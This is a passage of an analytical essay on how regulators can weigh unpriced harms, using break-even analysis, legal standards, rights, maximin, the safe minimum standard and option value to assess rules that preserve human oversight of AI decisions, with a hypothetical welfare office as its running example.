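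### Harm to rights in a formula

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it counts damage to fundamental rights as harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines whether this definition can work as a formula, and points out that the Commission published no method for calculating risk, either in 2021 or in its later guidelines.

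The estimated probability of harm depends on which event the analyst chooses. If the welfare office's system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of violating a claimant's rights, the risk in any one case looks negligible. Over 100,000 claims, the office should expect ten violations, and at least one is almost certain. The estimate also depends on how much data the supplier collects. A supplier that checks 300 decisions and finds no violations could report a probability of zero, but even if the true rate were 1%, or 1,000 violations a year, a sample of 300 would contain none about one time in 20. Suppliers often classify their own systems, so they have a reason to choose whichever definition gives the lower risk, and even to collect little data. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking".

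Severity is harder to measure because many rights have no natural unit. Courts sometimes award money, and one EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. No court has set a comparable sum for damage to democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, for example from low to very high, and basing the order on how courts and legislators have balanced rights.

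Severity ranks can't simply be multiplied by probabilities, however. Suppose a high-severity harm has a probability of 10% and a medium-severity harm has a probability of 20%. If medium counts as 2 and high as 3, the high-severity harm scores 0.3 and the medium one 0.4, so the medium one looks worse. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, so that medium counts as 10 and high as 100, the scores are 10 and 2, and the high-severity harm looks worse. Both scales rank the severities in the same order, so the result depends on the distances between the ranks, which the ranking does not provide.

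Gasiola and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty with an approach they call severity-first. A regulator first decides which harms are severe enough to matter, and considers probability only for those. They argue that the Act already works this way. For instance, it bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in each case. The supplier of a system on the high-risk list can then avoid the requirements by showing that it poses no significant risk in practice.

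This approach suits disempowerment better than the bank formula does, because nobody knows the annual probability of disempowerment and a regulator can act without it. The regulator would still have to compare harm with money, since Gasiola and colleagues would also weigh the reduction in risk against the cost of regulation to companies and public authorities. Someone also has to judge how much risk is acceptable.

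The Act also generally classifies one use of AI at a time. If 100 welfare offices each lost a little of their ability to work without AI, each loss might be too small to count as severe, even if together the losses left a government unable to change course. Gasiola and colleagues raise a similar problem with social media, where thousands of posts may together do significant harm even if the harm from each is negligible. Regulators could assess the combined effect of many systems, but they would first have to decide who was responsible for a loss that no single office had caused.

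### Do unpriced benefits count for less?

Officials in Brussels and California estimated the cost of the staff time that companies would spend on compliance. They cited monetary figures for benefits only where the losses were already measured in money, as lost GDP or criminals' takings. They described discrimination, privacy and control only in words. Many people suspect that benefits described only in words carry less weight in the final decision.

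Governments have adopted AI rules to secure benefits they had not priced. The EU adopted a law mainly to protect safety and rights, which the Commission had declined to price, and the European Parliament added the duty to assess effects on rights. California adopted its rules on automated decisions without putting a dollar value on any of the rules' benefits.

The evidence is stronger on how closely officials examine costs and benefits. The Scrutiny Board questioned the Commission's cost figures twice and never asked how many rights violations the law would prevent. When California narrowed its rules, the agency could report a saving of $4.89 billion, while people who wanted to keep the deleted protections had no official figure to compare with it. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that reports by 18 American state committees on AI emphasised its benefits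 and tended to treat its risks briefly. The study did not test whether putting a price on the risks would have changed how much attention the committees gave them.

One package of California rules offers a rough test of whether putting a dollar value on a rule's benefits helps protect it. The package included cybersecurity audits, whose benefits were given an enormous dollar value, and rules on automated decisions, whose benefits were given none. The agency weakened both. It gave some businesses until 2030 to complete their first audit and no longer required company boards to certify the results. The rules on automated decisions lost more of their substance, because people could opt out in fewer situations. This fits the idea that dollar values protect rules, but political pressure could have produced the same result even if every benefit had been given one. The National Law Review reports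 that the rules on automated decisions were an especially contentious part of the package, and that Governor Gavin Newsom was among those who warned the agency against stifling innovation.

The cases therefore suggest only that governments will adopt a rule for benefits they have not priced, but that those benefits are easier to give up when officials later decide how strict the rule should be or when it should start. Neither the Commission, when it compared its options, nor California, in its final statement, used break-even analysis to calculate how large the unpriced benefits would have to be to justify the cost.

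## How does break-even analysis work when a benefit has no price?

In break-even analysis, an analyst who can't put a price on a benefit calculates how much it would have to be worth to cover a rule's costs. Officials then have to decide only whether the benefit is worth at least that much. American agencies have used this method for rules on matters such as terrorism, prison rape and wheelchair access. It works best when only one number is missing. For a rule against human disempowerment, both the size of the loss and the rule's effect on its probability are unknown.

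### The formula

The net benefit of a rule is still *(q₀ − q₁) × D − C*, the fall in the loss's yearly probability times its size, minus the rule's yearly cost. The rule breaks even when this is zero, which happens when

*D = C / (q₀ − q₁)*

If a smoke alarm costs £10 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious fire by 1 in 1,000, it is worth having if a fire would cost more than £10 / 0.001, or £10,000. A homeowner can know that a fire would cost more than that without valuing the house exactly. Conversely, if a fire would cost £200,000, the alarm has to lower the yearly chance by only £10 / £200,000, or 1 in 20,000.

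Bank capital is a good test of the method because economists can compare the break-even figure with their estimates of the loss from a crisis. According to the Basel Committee's 2010 averages, an extra percentage point of capital costs 0.09% of output a year. Raising the capital ratio from 7% to 8% lowers the yearly probability of a crisis by 1.6 percentage points, so the increase is worthwhile if a crisis costs more than 0.09 / 0.016, or 5.6% of a year's output. All 13 estimates the committee collected are higher than that.

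Going from 12% to 13% lowers the probability of a crisis by only 0.2 points, so the increase is justified only if a crisis costs more than 45% of a year's output. Going from 13% to 14% lowers it by 0.1 points, which raises the break-even figure to 90%. Seven of the 13 estimates are above 45%, and six of those are above 90%. The seventh is 63%, the committee's central figure, so the choice between 13% and 14% depends on how much regulators trust that one estimate.

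These thresholds are less precise than they look. The committee published its probabilities to one decimal place, so a fall of 0.2 points between two rounded figures could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Because analysts divide by that fall to get the break-even cost, the true figure for the step to 13% could be as low as 30% or as high as 90%.

### An oversight rule that costs $2 billion

Suppose a government could spend $2 billion a year on keeping people able to understand and reverse important AI decisions. Suppose too that this would cut the yearly chance of a lasting loss of control by 0.1 percentage points. Both figures are invented. The loss would have to be worth

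*$2 billion / 0.001 = $2 trillion*

or about $7,700 for each of 260 million American adults. Put another way, each adult would pay $7.70 a year to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of the loss. Many people would probably say that permanently losing control of their government matters more to them than $7,700, and on these figures they should support the rule.

But the result depends almost entirely on the 0.1 points. The next table varies that figure and keeps the cost the same. The last column is based on an economy that produces $30 trillion a year.

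| Fall in the yearly chance (percentage points) | Break-even loss | Per adult | Share of a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 billion | $770 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | $2 trillion | $7,700 | 7% |
| 0.01 | $20 trillion | $77,000 | 67% |
| 0.001 | $200 trillion | $770,000 | 667% |
| 0 | No amount is enough | – | – |

Nobody has evidence to choose between these rows. The 2023 survey of AI researchers implies a yearly chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment of about 0.05% on one reading and 0.9% on another. On the lower reading, no rule could cut the chance by 0.1 percentage points, because the whole risk is only half that. A rule that removed a tenth of the risk would break even if control were worth $40 trillion ($154,000 an adult) on the lower reading, or $2.2 trillion ($8,500 an adult) on the higher one. People who agreed on the value of control could therefore still disagree about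 the rule, because they read the risk differently.

The calculation also has to allow for the possibility that output rises as people lose control. If *G* is the value of that extra output and *U* is the unpriced loss, the rule breaks even when

*U = C / (q₀ − q₁) + G*

If replacing people with AI permanently raised output by 2%, then at a discount rate of 5%, *G* would be 42% of a year's output, or $12.6 trillion. The unpriced loss would then have to be worth $14.6 trillion, or about $56,000 per adult. Of that total, $12.6 trillion is the value of the extra output, so even a rule that cost nothing would fail the test unless people valued control at more than that.

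### Prisons, toilets and rear-view cameras

Officials had more information in the American precedents. In 2012 the Justice Department issued national standards for preventing rape in prisons, at a cost of $468.5 million a year. Its officials could put a price on the harm but did not know how much of it the standards would prevent. They used a survey and legal compensation to value avoiding the most serious category of abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile. They calculated that the standards would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total.

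Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, broadly approves of this analysis but thinks the Department should have explained why 1,671 was a realistic minimum. A small percentage can sound easy to achieve even when nobody has shown that a rule will achieve it. Sunstein also objects to the survey, which asked residents of one region what they would pay to prevent rape in general rather than to reduce a risk they faced themselves. Asking prisoners about their own risk would have been little better, because most have hardly any money. Legal compensation was therefore probably the best measure available.

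The Department's 2010 rules required more space around toilets so that wheelchair users could move onto the toilet from the side without help. The Department knew roughly how often people would benefit but not what each occasion was worth, because it could price some of the benefits but not safety, independence or the avoidance of humiliation.

| | Doors that open outwards | Doors that open inwards |
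|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost not covered by priced benefits | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Uses a year by people who would benefit | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Break-even value of each use | 4.8 cents | $2.20 |

The Department concluded that people would value the unpriced benefits at more than this. It did not have to price dignity, which should appeal to anyone who shares Bayefsky's objection to doing so. But by going ahead, it implied that dignity and the other unpriced benefits were together worth at least $2.20 a use in the more expensive case.

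Dividing a cost into tiny amounts can make almost any rule look cheap. Sunstein points out that an employee who uses the toilet twice a day for 300 working days makes 600 visits a year, which come to $1,320 at $2.20 each. It is much less obvious that a year's access is worth $1,320 than that a single visit is worth $2.20. The same draft accidentally illustrates the danger by putting the cost of a rule that takes $3 a day from every American at a little over $3 billion a year, when the correct figure is about $350 billion. The oversight rule has the same weakness, because $7.70 a year sounds trivial and $2 trillion sounds enormous, although both describe the same trade-off.

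The Department of Transportation's 2014 rule on rear-view cameras was a closer case. The department expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring $265 million to $396 million in priced benefits. To justify the difference, it cited benefits it had not priced, including easier parking and sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. It did not calculate a break-even point.

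Sunstein did the break-even calculation afterwards, starting from a shortfall of about $200 million. If 6 million vehicles would otherwise have had no camera, drivers would have to value the convenience at about $33 a vehicle to close the gap. Sunstein suggests that it is worth at least $30, which comes to $180 million. (The draft says 60,000 vehicles, but the total requires 6 million.) Valuing a young child's life at $18 million instead of $9 million, as one study of parents suggests, adds another $45 million and closes the gap. But the $30 is a guess, and it is too close to the $33 threshold to show whether drivers value the convenience enough. Cameras cost about $45 for many cars, and many buyers had not chosen to pay for one. Sunstein's explanation is that they had not yet learned how useful a camera was. That may be true, but officials could use the same explanation to discount any evidence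 that buyers do not want something.

Terrorism looks like a better precedent for disempowerment, since attacks are rare and nobody knows how many a rule will prevent. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed restricting sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into bombs, at a cost of about $95.5 million a year. It valued the damage from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing at $1.35 billion, most of it for 168 deaths at $6 million each. The rule would break even if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years. Officials could check whether that was plausible by looking at how often people had attempted such attacks. Analysts have no earlier case of a lasting loss of control to AI from which to estimate either a cost or a frequency.

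### What American law requires

Presidents set most of the legal framework through executive orders. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, directs agencies to maximise net benefits and requires most of them to send important rules to the White House for review. Executive Order 13563, issued in 2011, directs agencies to quantify costs and benefits "as accurately as possible", but also lets them consider values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including equity, fairness and human dignity. Sunstein, who ran the White House review office from 2009 to 2012, writes that the reference to dignity was entirely new. Opponents of a rule can't sue an agency for breaking these orders, and the White House can waive the requirements.

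The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis, tells agencies to carry out a break-even analysis whenever unquantified effects are likely to be important. It also tells them to use "professional judgment" to decide how important those effects are, but it does not explain how to use the break-even figure.

OMB (2023) replaced this version in November 2023. In January 2025, Executive Order 14192 directed the office to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text. The argument over the guidance has continued. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026), which began as peer review comments on the 2023 draft, supports a revision with some caveats.

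The choice of version makes a large difference when harms develop slowly. The 2003 text uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, while the default rate in the 2023 text was 2%, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. If the harm came 30 years after a loss of control, it would have to be worth $3.6 trillion at that time for the $2 billion rule to break even with a 2% discount rate, $4.9 trillion with a 3% rate and $15.2 trillion with a 7% rate.

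Executive Order 14215, issued in February 2025, extended White House review to independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision and regulation of banks, including capital rules. It would also cover any AI rule that an independent agency wrote, such as one on automated trading.

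Courts can also strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary or ignores something that a statute requires it to consider. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected a rule that would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. The judges criticised the SEC for neither quantifying some costs nor explaining why it could not. Sunstein writes that courts seem to demand extensive quantification from financial regulators, even though the effects of financial rules are exceptionally hard to estimate.

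*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) shows the risk of leaving benefits unpriced. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited mercury emissions from power plants at a cost of $9.6 billion a year. The only benefit of lower mercury that it priced was preventing small IQ losses in children whose mothers ate contaminated fish while pregnant. This would save about 511 IQ points a year nationwide, worth roughly $5 million. The agency described effects on memory, the heart and the immune system but did not price them. It also expected tens of billions of dollars in benefits from reducing other pollutants, but did not rely on them to defend its decision to regulate mercury. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate.

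Masur and Posner (2016) argue in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* that a fuller estimate might have saved the rule. To illustrate such an estimate, they assume that mercury gives each of 16.7 million exposed adults a 1-in-50,000 chance of a fatal heart attack each year. A 2% cut in mercury would then prevent about seven deaths, worth roughly $50 million. This is ten times the benefit the agency priced, but only about half a percent of the cost. To break even on mercury alone, the rule would need unpriced effects worth nearly $9.6 billion, and the example makes that seem less likely.

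The Court did not require agencies to put every benefit into dollars, but an agency can also lose a case by leaving a benefit out. In 2008 another appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards because the agency had put no dollar value on lower greenhouse gas emissions. A regulator defending the oversight rule in court would have a cost of $2 billion and no priced benefit to set against it. A break-even figure would at least show the judges what the regulator must believe for the rule to be worth its cost, but the regulator would still need reasons to believe it.

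### Do agencies use unpriced benefits to get the result they want?

Agencies very rarely quantify all of a rule's costs and benefits. Masur and Posner examined all 106 major rules that American agencies issued from 2010 to 2013 and found only two in which the agency had fully quantified both.

| What the agency quantified | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and benefits | 2 |
| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
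| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that 36.7% of the 30 major rules the White House reviewed in fiscal year 2023, excluding those that only transfer federal money, still "did not quantify either costs or benefits".

Masur and Posner suspect that agencies sometimes find it convenient to say that missing benefits can't be quantified, because an agency that admits that a rule fails its own cost-benefit analysis will be embarrassed and may lose in court. Officials might also use such benefits to justify bad rules that they want for political reasons. Masur and Posner do not test this. But they also think that omitted benefits lead agencies to regulate too little. A former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told them that people used to think it had "stacked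 the deck" against new rules by counting only effects on human health.

Some of their examples look like excuses. Agencies said that a benefit or cost was impossible in principle to quantify in only nine of the 106 rules, and in six of these they cited values such as equity and dignity. In all six, they also expected ordinary economic benefits that they could have estimated. The Department of Labor, for instance, defended a 2013 rule on hiring military veterans partly on grounds of equity. Its own data showed that veterans had higher incomes and lower unemployment than other people, so the rule may have made incomes less equal.

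Break-even analysis doesn't prevent this kind of reasoning. In 2011 officials analysed a rule on loading and unloading tanker trucks and found that it would break even if it prevented about 40% of the relevant accidents at the affected firms. They then called 40% a reasonable assumption, citing research and expert judgement. They may have been right, but when an estimate exactly matches the break-even point, readers may suspect that officials worked backwards. An agency that wanted the oversight rule could likewise say that a cut of 0.1 percentage points seemed reasonable.

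Masur and Posner therefore call the break-even sum "idle". Officials who approve a rule must believe that its benefits exceed the threshold, and that belief rests on some estimate, however vague. Masur and Posner want agencies to publish the estimate even if it is a guess, say how confident they are in it, and revise it as evidence comes in. In one of their examples, an official suspects that a chemical is dangerous but has no good studies of its effect on people. The official guesses that it gives each of 100 workers a 1% chance of dying, and gives half of them ten headaches a year that they would pay $20 each to avoid. With a life valued at $6 million, the benefit of protecting them is

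*100 × 0.01 × $6 million + 50 × 10 × $20 = $6,010,000*

which is well above the $1 million cost of supplying masks. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the guess about deaths, and once the official has published that guess, other people can challenge it.

This is good advice for chemicals, because researchers can follow the workers' health and correct the estimate. It would be much less useful for a permanent loss of control. Suppose the yearly chance of such a loss is 0.5% without the oversight rule and 0.4% with it. The chance of no loss in five years is then 97.5% without the rule and 98% with it, so five years without a loss would be almost no evidence of whether the rule worked. If the loss did happen, the evidence would come too late to act on.

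Sunstein defends break-even analysis because it makes agencies show what they know and what they don't. He finds it most helpful when an agency can set a lower or upper limit on a benefit, which may be enough to decide the case. An agency that can't set a limit can compare the break-even figure with prices that regulators already use. The EPA has valued an emergency visit for asthma at $430 and a case of chronic lung disease at $21,000. The oversight rule's threshold of $7,700 an adult falls between them, and most people would probably consider a permanent loss of political control worse than an asthma attack.

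If an agency has neither limits nor comparisons to use, Sunstein would have it give a conditional justification, stating what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile. Sunstein admits that the critics have a point here, because such a statement may not tell officials what to do. It does let other people examine the assumptions and revisit them later. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) proposes similar guidance for probabilities. An agency that can't estimate a probability with confidence would have to say so, explain why the outcome matters, summarise the credible evidence and give its own assessment.

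Sunstein and his critics disagree less than the word "idle" suggests, since both want officials to quantify what they can and show their assumptions. Masur and Posner are probably right that agencies should go further and publish a best estimate for bank capital or school lunches. For disempowerment, though, a single figure such as 0.037 percentage points would mostly hide how little is known, and a table of thresholds is more honest.

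### When break-even analysis settles a case

The method settles a case when every plausible value is on the same side of the threshold. It favors raising bank capital from 7% to 8%, because even the lowest estimate of a crisis's cost is nearly three times the break-even figure. It can also show that a rule isn't worth its cost. Sunstein imagines spending $200 million to make modest improvements to 20 small lakes or rivers that hardly anyone uses. Each improvement would have to be worth $10 million to break even, and officials could conclude without a survey that it isn't.

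When the plausible values fall on both sides of the break-even point, the analysis only replaces a guess about one number with a guess about another. Sunstein describes a financial rule that costs between $300 million and $5 billion and is meant to prevent a crisis that would cost between $150 billion and $51 trillion. With the highest cost and the smallest crisis, the rule must lower the probability of a crisis by 3.3 percentage points to break even. With the lowest cost and the largest crisis, a reduction of 0.0006 percentage points is enough. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 5,000, so almost any view of the rule is consistent with one of them.

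Existing estimates suggest that losing electoral democracy might cost at least 100% of a year's output, or $30 trillion. If a loss of control to AI had that effect, the $2 billion oversight rule would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of losing control by more than 1 in 15,000, even if nobody valued self-government for its own sake. This rough limit assumes the economy still depends on human workers, so it wouldn't apply if AI did most of the work.

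The other limit is the value of a statistical life, which Sunstein suggests as a ceiling for harms less serious than death. At $11 million a life, an adult would pay the rule's $7.70 a year to avoid a 1-in-1.4 million chance of dying. If the rule cut the chance of losing control by less than that, it would not break even, even if every adult thought the loss as bad as death. The ceiling may be too low, because some people would think the loss worse than death and because it leaves out children and later generations.

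The decision depends on how much people value control when the figure is between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. No study shows whether a real oversight rule would fall within, above or below that range.

Sunstein also recognises that break-even analysis may not be able to handle some decisions at all. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for choices so large that they change the values of the person who makes them. Someone facing such a choice can't simply ask whether the benefits are large enough, because they may judge those benefits by different standards afterwards. Sunstein thinks governments occasionally face similar choices about their basic values and hopes that these are extremely rare. A decision to hand over control permanently would be one of them, and using a threshold of $7,700 an adult means assuming that today's adults are the right people to set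 the price.

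## What can regulators do without any price?

Regulators can decide how much protection to require without putting a price on the harm. They can meet a standard that a legislature has set, treat rights as limits, guard against the worst case, keep their options open, or score the options against several criteria. Each method still depends on someone's judgement of what protection is worth, but a different person makes that judgement or makes it at a different stage.

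Suppose the supplier of the welfare office's AI system now offers a version whose decisions staff can understand and reverse. It still decides 100,000 claims a year and refuses 30,000, 4,000 of them wrongly. The office has to decide how many reviewers to keep. A review takes four hours at £30 an hour, so it costs £120.

| Option | Reviewers | Yearly cost | Wrong refusals that stand | Time needed to run the office without the system |
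|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | 0 | £0 | 4,000 | Perhaps never possible |
| Review on request (10,000 a year) | 24 | £1.2 million | 3,100 | Three years |
| Review of every refusal | 71 | £3.6 million | 1,000 | One year |
| Review of every decision | 235 | £12 million | 1,000 | None |

At the earlier figure of £1,000 of harm per wrong refusal, review on request costs £1.2 million and prevents £0.9 million of harm, while review of every refusal costs £3.6 million and prevents £3 million. Because both cost more than the harm they prevent, an office that counted only these effects would dismiss all its reviewers. The case for keeping any of them rests on the unpriced ability to explain a decision, overturn it and take the work back.

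### A standard set by the legislature

A legislature can set how much protection people must have and leave a regulator to find the cheapest way to provide it. Economists call the regulator's part cost-effectiveness analysis. It needs prices for staff and equipment, but not for the harm. If the law allowed at most 1% of claims to end in a wrong refusal that stands, the office would review every refusal, because reviewing every decision would cost £8.4 million more without correcting any more wrong refusals. If the law allowed 3.5%, review on request would be enough.

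American air quality law works this way. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". After the agency revised its standards for ozone and particulate matter in 1997, trucking companies, other businesses and three states argued that it should have considered the cost. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001) that it may not. The agency must find the highest concentration that public health can tolerate and then lower it to leave a margin. The challengers pointed out that a very strict standard could close whole industries and damage the health of workers who lost their incomes. The justices agreed, but held that Congress had dealt with that possibility elsewhere in the Act. The agency considers cost later, for example when it sets emission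 limits for new factories or decides how long carmakers have to comply.

Congress appears to have made the value judgement, but it used the word "requisite" without specifying how much illness is too much. A lower court thought this left the agency with no principle to follow. The Supreme Court answered that a statute need not specify how much of a harm is too much. Officials therefore make much of the judgement themselves, and they can't give cost as their reason. This is most awkward for a pollutant that does some harm at any concentration, because the only completely safe limit is zero. Resources' *Clean Air*, an article on the ruling, calls the belief that clean air is priceless an "appealing, and expensive, faith".

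Congress has also used two other standards, which Keating distinguishes. A "safe-level" standard requires regulators to remove every significant risk, while a "feasibility" standard requires them to reduce risk as far as an activity can bear and still flourish. A 1996 law on pesticides in food uses a safe-level standard, and the Clean Air Act's rules on hazardous pollutants use a feasibility standard. A feasibility standard would require the welfare office to review every decision, because the AI system saves it £15 million a year compared with caseworkers and the reviews would cost £12 million. An office that saved only £10 million could not afford this and would review only the refusals. Its claimants would get less protection even though they had as much to lose, because feasibility depends on how profitable the activity is.

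A standard also protects only what it measures. If the supplier could cut wrong refusals to 1,000 by improving its software for £1 million, the office would meet the 1% standard more cheaply and without any reviewers. To preserve human control, a legislature would have to write a standard for it, such as how quickly the office must be able to run without the system. Legislators would then have to choose between one year and three years, and they would have no better evidence about the value of control than anyone else.

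### Rights as limits

A legislature or court can instead rule some options out. The EU's highest court did this in June 2022 in a case about airline passengers' data, which governments search for possible terrorists and serious criminals. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that the directive behind these searches requires a person to review every match the computer finds. The court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the court's reasoning that such systems are so opaque that it may be "impossible to understand the reason" for a match, which would keep a passenger from effectively challenging the match in court.

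If claimants have the same right to an effective remedy, the welfare office can't dismiss all its reviewers, however much money that would save. But most rights are not absolute, and judges use a proportionality test to decide when a government may limit them. They usually ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining intrusion.

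Saving public money is a legitimate aim, and dismissing reviewers does save money. Review on request intrudes less on claimants' rights but saves £1.2 million less, so a strict judge could say that it doesn't work equally well. The case would then depend on the final question, where the judge weighs £1.2 million against the loss of any remedy for 30,000 refused families. Most judges would probably find for the families. They would be making the same comparison as an analyst, but they would give reasons instead of setting a price.

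Even limits that look fixed usually result from lawmakers weighing competing aims beforehand. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons. Legislators had already decided that those aims were important enough to justify the intrusion.

The right to a remedy sets a minimum for the office but gives little guidance on how far to go beyond it. Review on request would probably satisfy a court, but it leaves 3,100 wrong refusals in place, largely because families who don't know the system made a mistake have no reason to ask. Rights also belong mainly to individuals. A claimant can sue over a refusal, but it's much less clear who could sue on the grounds that the office no longer had anyone who knew how to do its work.

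### Precaution and the worst case

Under the precautionary principle, regulators may act against a serious danger before scientists have established how likely it is. EU law has long applied the principle to environmental and health hazards. The principle does not specify how much action to take, but a stricter rule called maximin does. Under maximin, officials choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. They have to rank the worst outcomes, but they don't need prices or probabilities.

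Without reviewers, the welfare office's worst outcome might be a faulty update that makes the system refuse 20,000 eligible families a year, with nobody able to notice or correct it. If staff reviewed every decision, they would catch the fault at once, so under maximin the office should review every decision.

Sunstein objects to strong forms of precaution mainly because precautions carry risks too. If the £12 million would otherwise pay for home care, the worst result of hiring reviewers may be that neglected patients die. The answer then depends on which bad outcomes officials list, and people tend to notice some dangers much more readily than others.

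Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He also describes four conditions under which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so terrible that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify preventing it anyway. The other two are that very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, and that nobody can assign probabilities. The last fits disempowerment best. Even there, Sunstein sees a difficulty if preventing the danger would be very expensive or give up very large gains. A new technology may have a small or unknown chance of enormous benefits, and a rule that looks only at the worst case gives those benefits no weight.

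The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in a theory of justice, also limited it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and would otherwise risk outcomes they could hardly accept. The office meets the first condition, and may meet the third if it could never recover the ability to decide claims. Whether it meets the second depends on the cost, because £1.2 million for review on request is fairly easy to give up, but £12 million is most of what the system saves.

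### The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists developed a rule that keeps the caution of maximin but limits the cost. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed that society should keep enough of a species and its habitat to prevent extinction. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, argued that society should do so "unless its costs are unacceptably large". Bishop rejected strict maximin because, if losing a species could cost at most $300 million, the rule would have society pay $299,999,999 to save it, however unlikely the loss. Homeowners, by contrast, buy insurance when it is cheap and accept the risk when it costs too much.

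Bishop applied the standard to the California condor, a vulture with about 50 birds left. Protecting it meant leaving the oil under its main nesting area undeveloped, at a cost of at most about $3 million a year, which Bishop compared to about 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. Nobody could say what the condor might be worth to future science. Bishop called the choice "inherently a social decision" that economists could inform but not make.

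Suppose saving the condor costs $3 million and economists can measure $2 million in benefits. Officials then ask whether the remaining $1 million is too much for the present generation to pay to spare later generations the uncertainty. In break-even analysis, they would instead ask whether the unmeasured benefits are worth $1 million.

The welfare office would first have to identify its equivalent of extinction, the point where it could no longer train new caseworkers. If 24 reviewers are enough to pass on the skill, the standard supports review on request, which costs 8% of what the system saves. That is hard to call intolerable. The standard doesn't justify paying for 71 or 235 reviewers. Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the cost to be low in most cases if people acted early. This probably applies to offices too, since keeping 24 experienced staff is easier than recruiting replacements after they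 have all retired.

Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, describe the standard as a "soft constraint" that officials may abandon, but only after a more searching debate than they would hold over an ordinary trade-off. They also answer economists who doubt that extinctions cause large losses. One estimate put the value of an additional species for drug research at only about $33,000, on assumptions that many would consider generous. Bishop and Scott accept that fears of large losses may be exaggerated, but they think decision-makers know too little to rely on such figures, because nobody has yet thought of some of the possible outcomes.

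The rule's weakness is that it does not define an unacceptable cost. Almost any sum looks small compared with national spending on chewing gum. If 300 public offices each kept a team like this one, they would spend £360 million a year, and a finance minister might reasonably find that unacceptable even though each office spent a modest amount.

### Keeping the option open

An office that has dismissed its reviewers may be unable to replace them, because nobody left will know how to judge a claim. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied such irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They showed that when people will know more later, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of average outcomes leaves out.

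If we count only the effects that have a price, the team that reviews every refusal makes a net loss of £3 million in its first five years, because it costs £18 million and prevents £15 million of harm. The office doesn't know whether the system will then improve or get worse, and each is equally likely. Over the next five years, reviewers would prevent only £5 million of harm if it improves and £27 million if it gets worse. The table gives the net benefit of each plan in millions of pounds, without discounting.

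| Plan | First five years | Next five, if the system improves | Next five, if it gets worse | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the team now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the team for ten years whatever happens | −3 | −13 | 9 | −5 |
| Keep the team for five years, then decide | −3 | 0 | 9 | 1.5 |

An analyst who had to choose now between the first two plans would dismiss the team, since it would prevent an average of £16 million of harm in the second period for £18 million. But the office can wait and keep the team only if the system gets worse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of waiting as the result in the first period plus the average value of the best choice in the second. Here that is

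*−3 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 9 = 1.5*

so the office should keep its reviewers for now, although they are expected to lose money in both periods.

Economists have used "option value" for two different amounts in this calculation. Fisher argued that the definitions used in environmental economics and investment theory were equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes this and separates the value of learning from the effect of postponement. In the example, learning how the system has turned out is worth £4.5 million to an office that still has its team. Keeping the team until then costs £3 million, so the net gain is £1.5 million.

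That gain does not include any value for human control, so the argument is useful to people who can't agree on that value. But the calculation still needs a price for wrong refusals and a probability that the system gets worse. If that probability is below one in three, the office should dismiss the team now. The argument also depends on dismissal being hard to reverse. If the office could rehire the same people at no cost, it should dismiss them today and call them back if the system got worse. That plan would be worth £4.5 million.

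The office must also be able to learn something by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that delay gains nothing if people will know no more later. In the original model, information arrives with time, but a welfare office gets it largely from the reviewers, since without them nobody would know how many refusals were wrong. This strengthens the case for keeping some reviewers, though a small team checking a random sample might learn nearly as much. A gradual loss of control across a whole society is harder to learn about, because no single office would see it happening.

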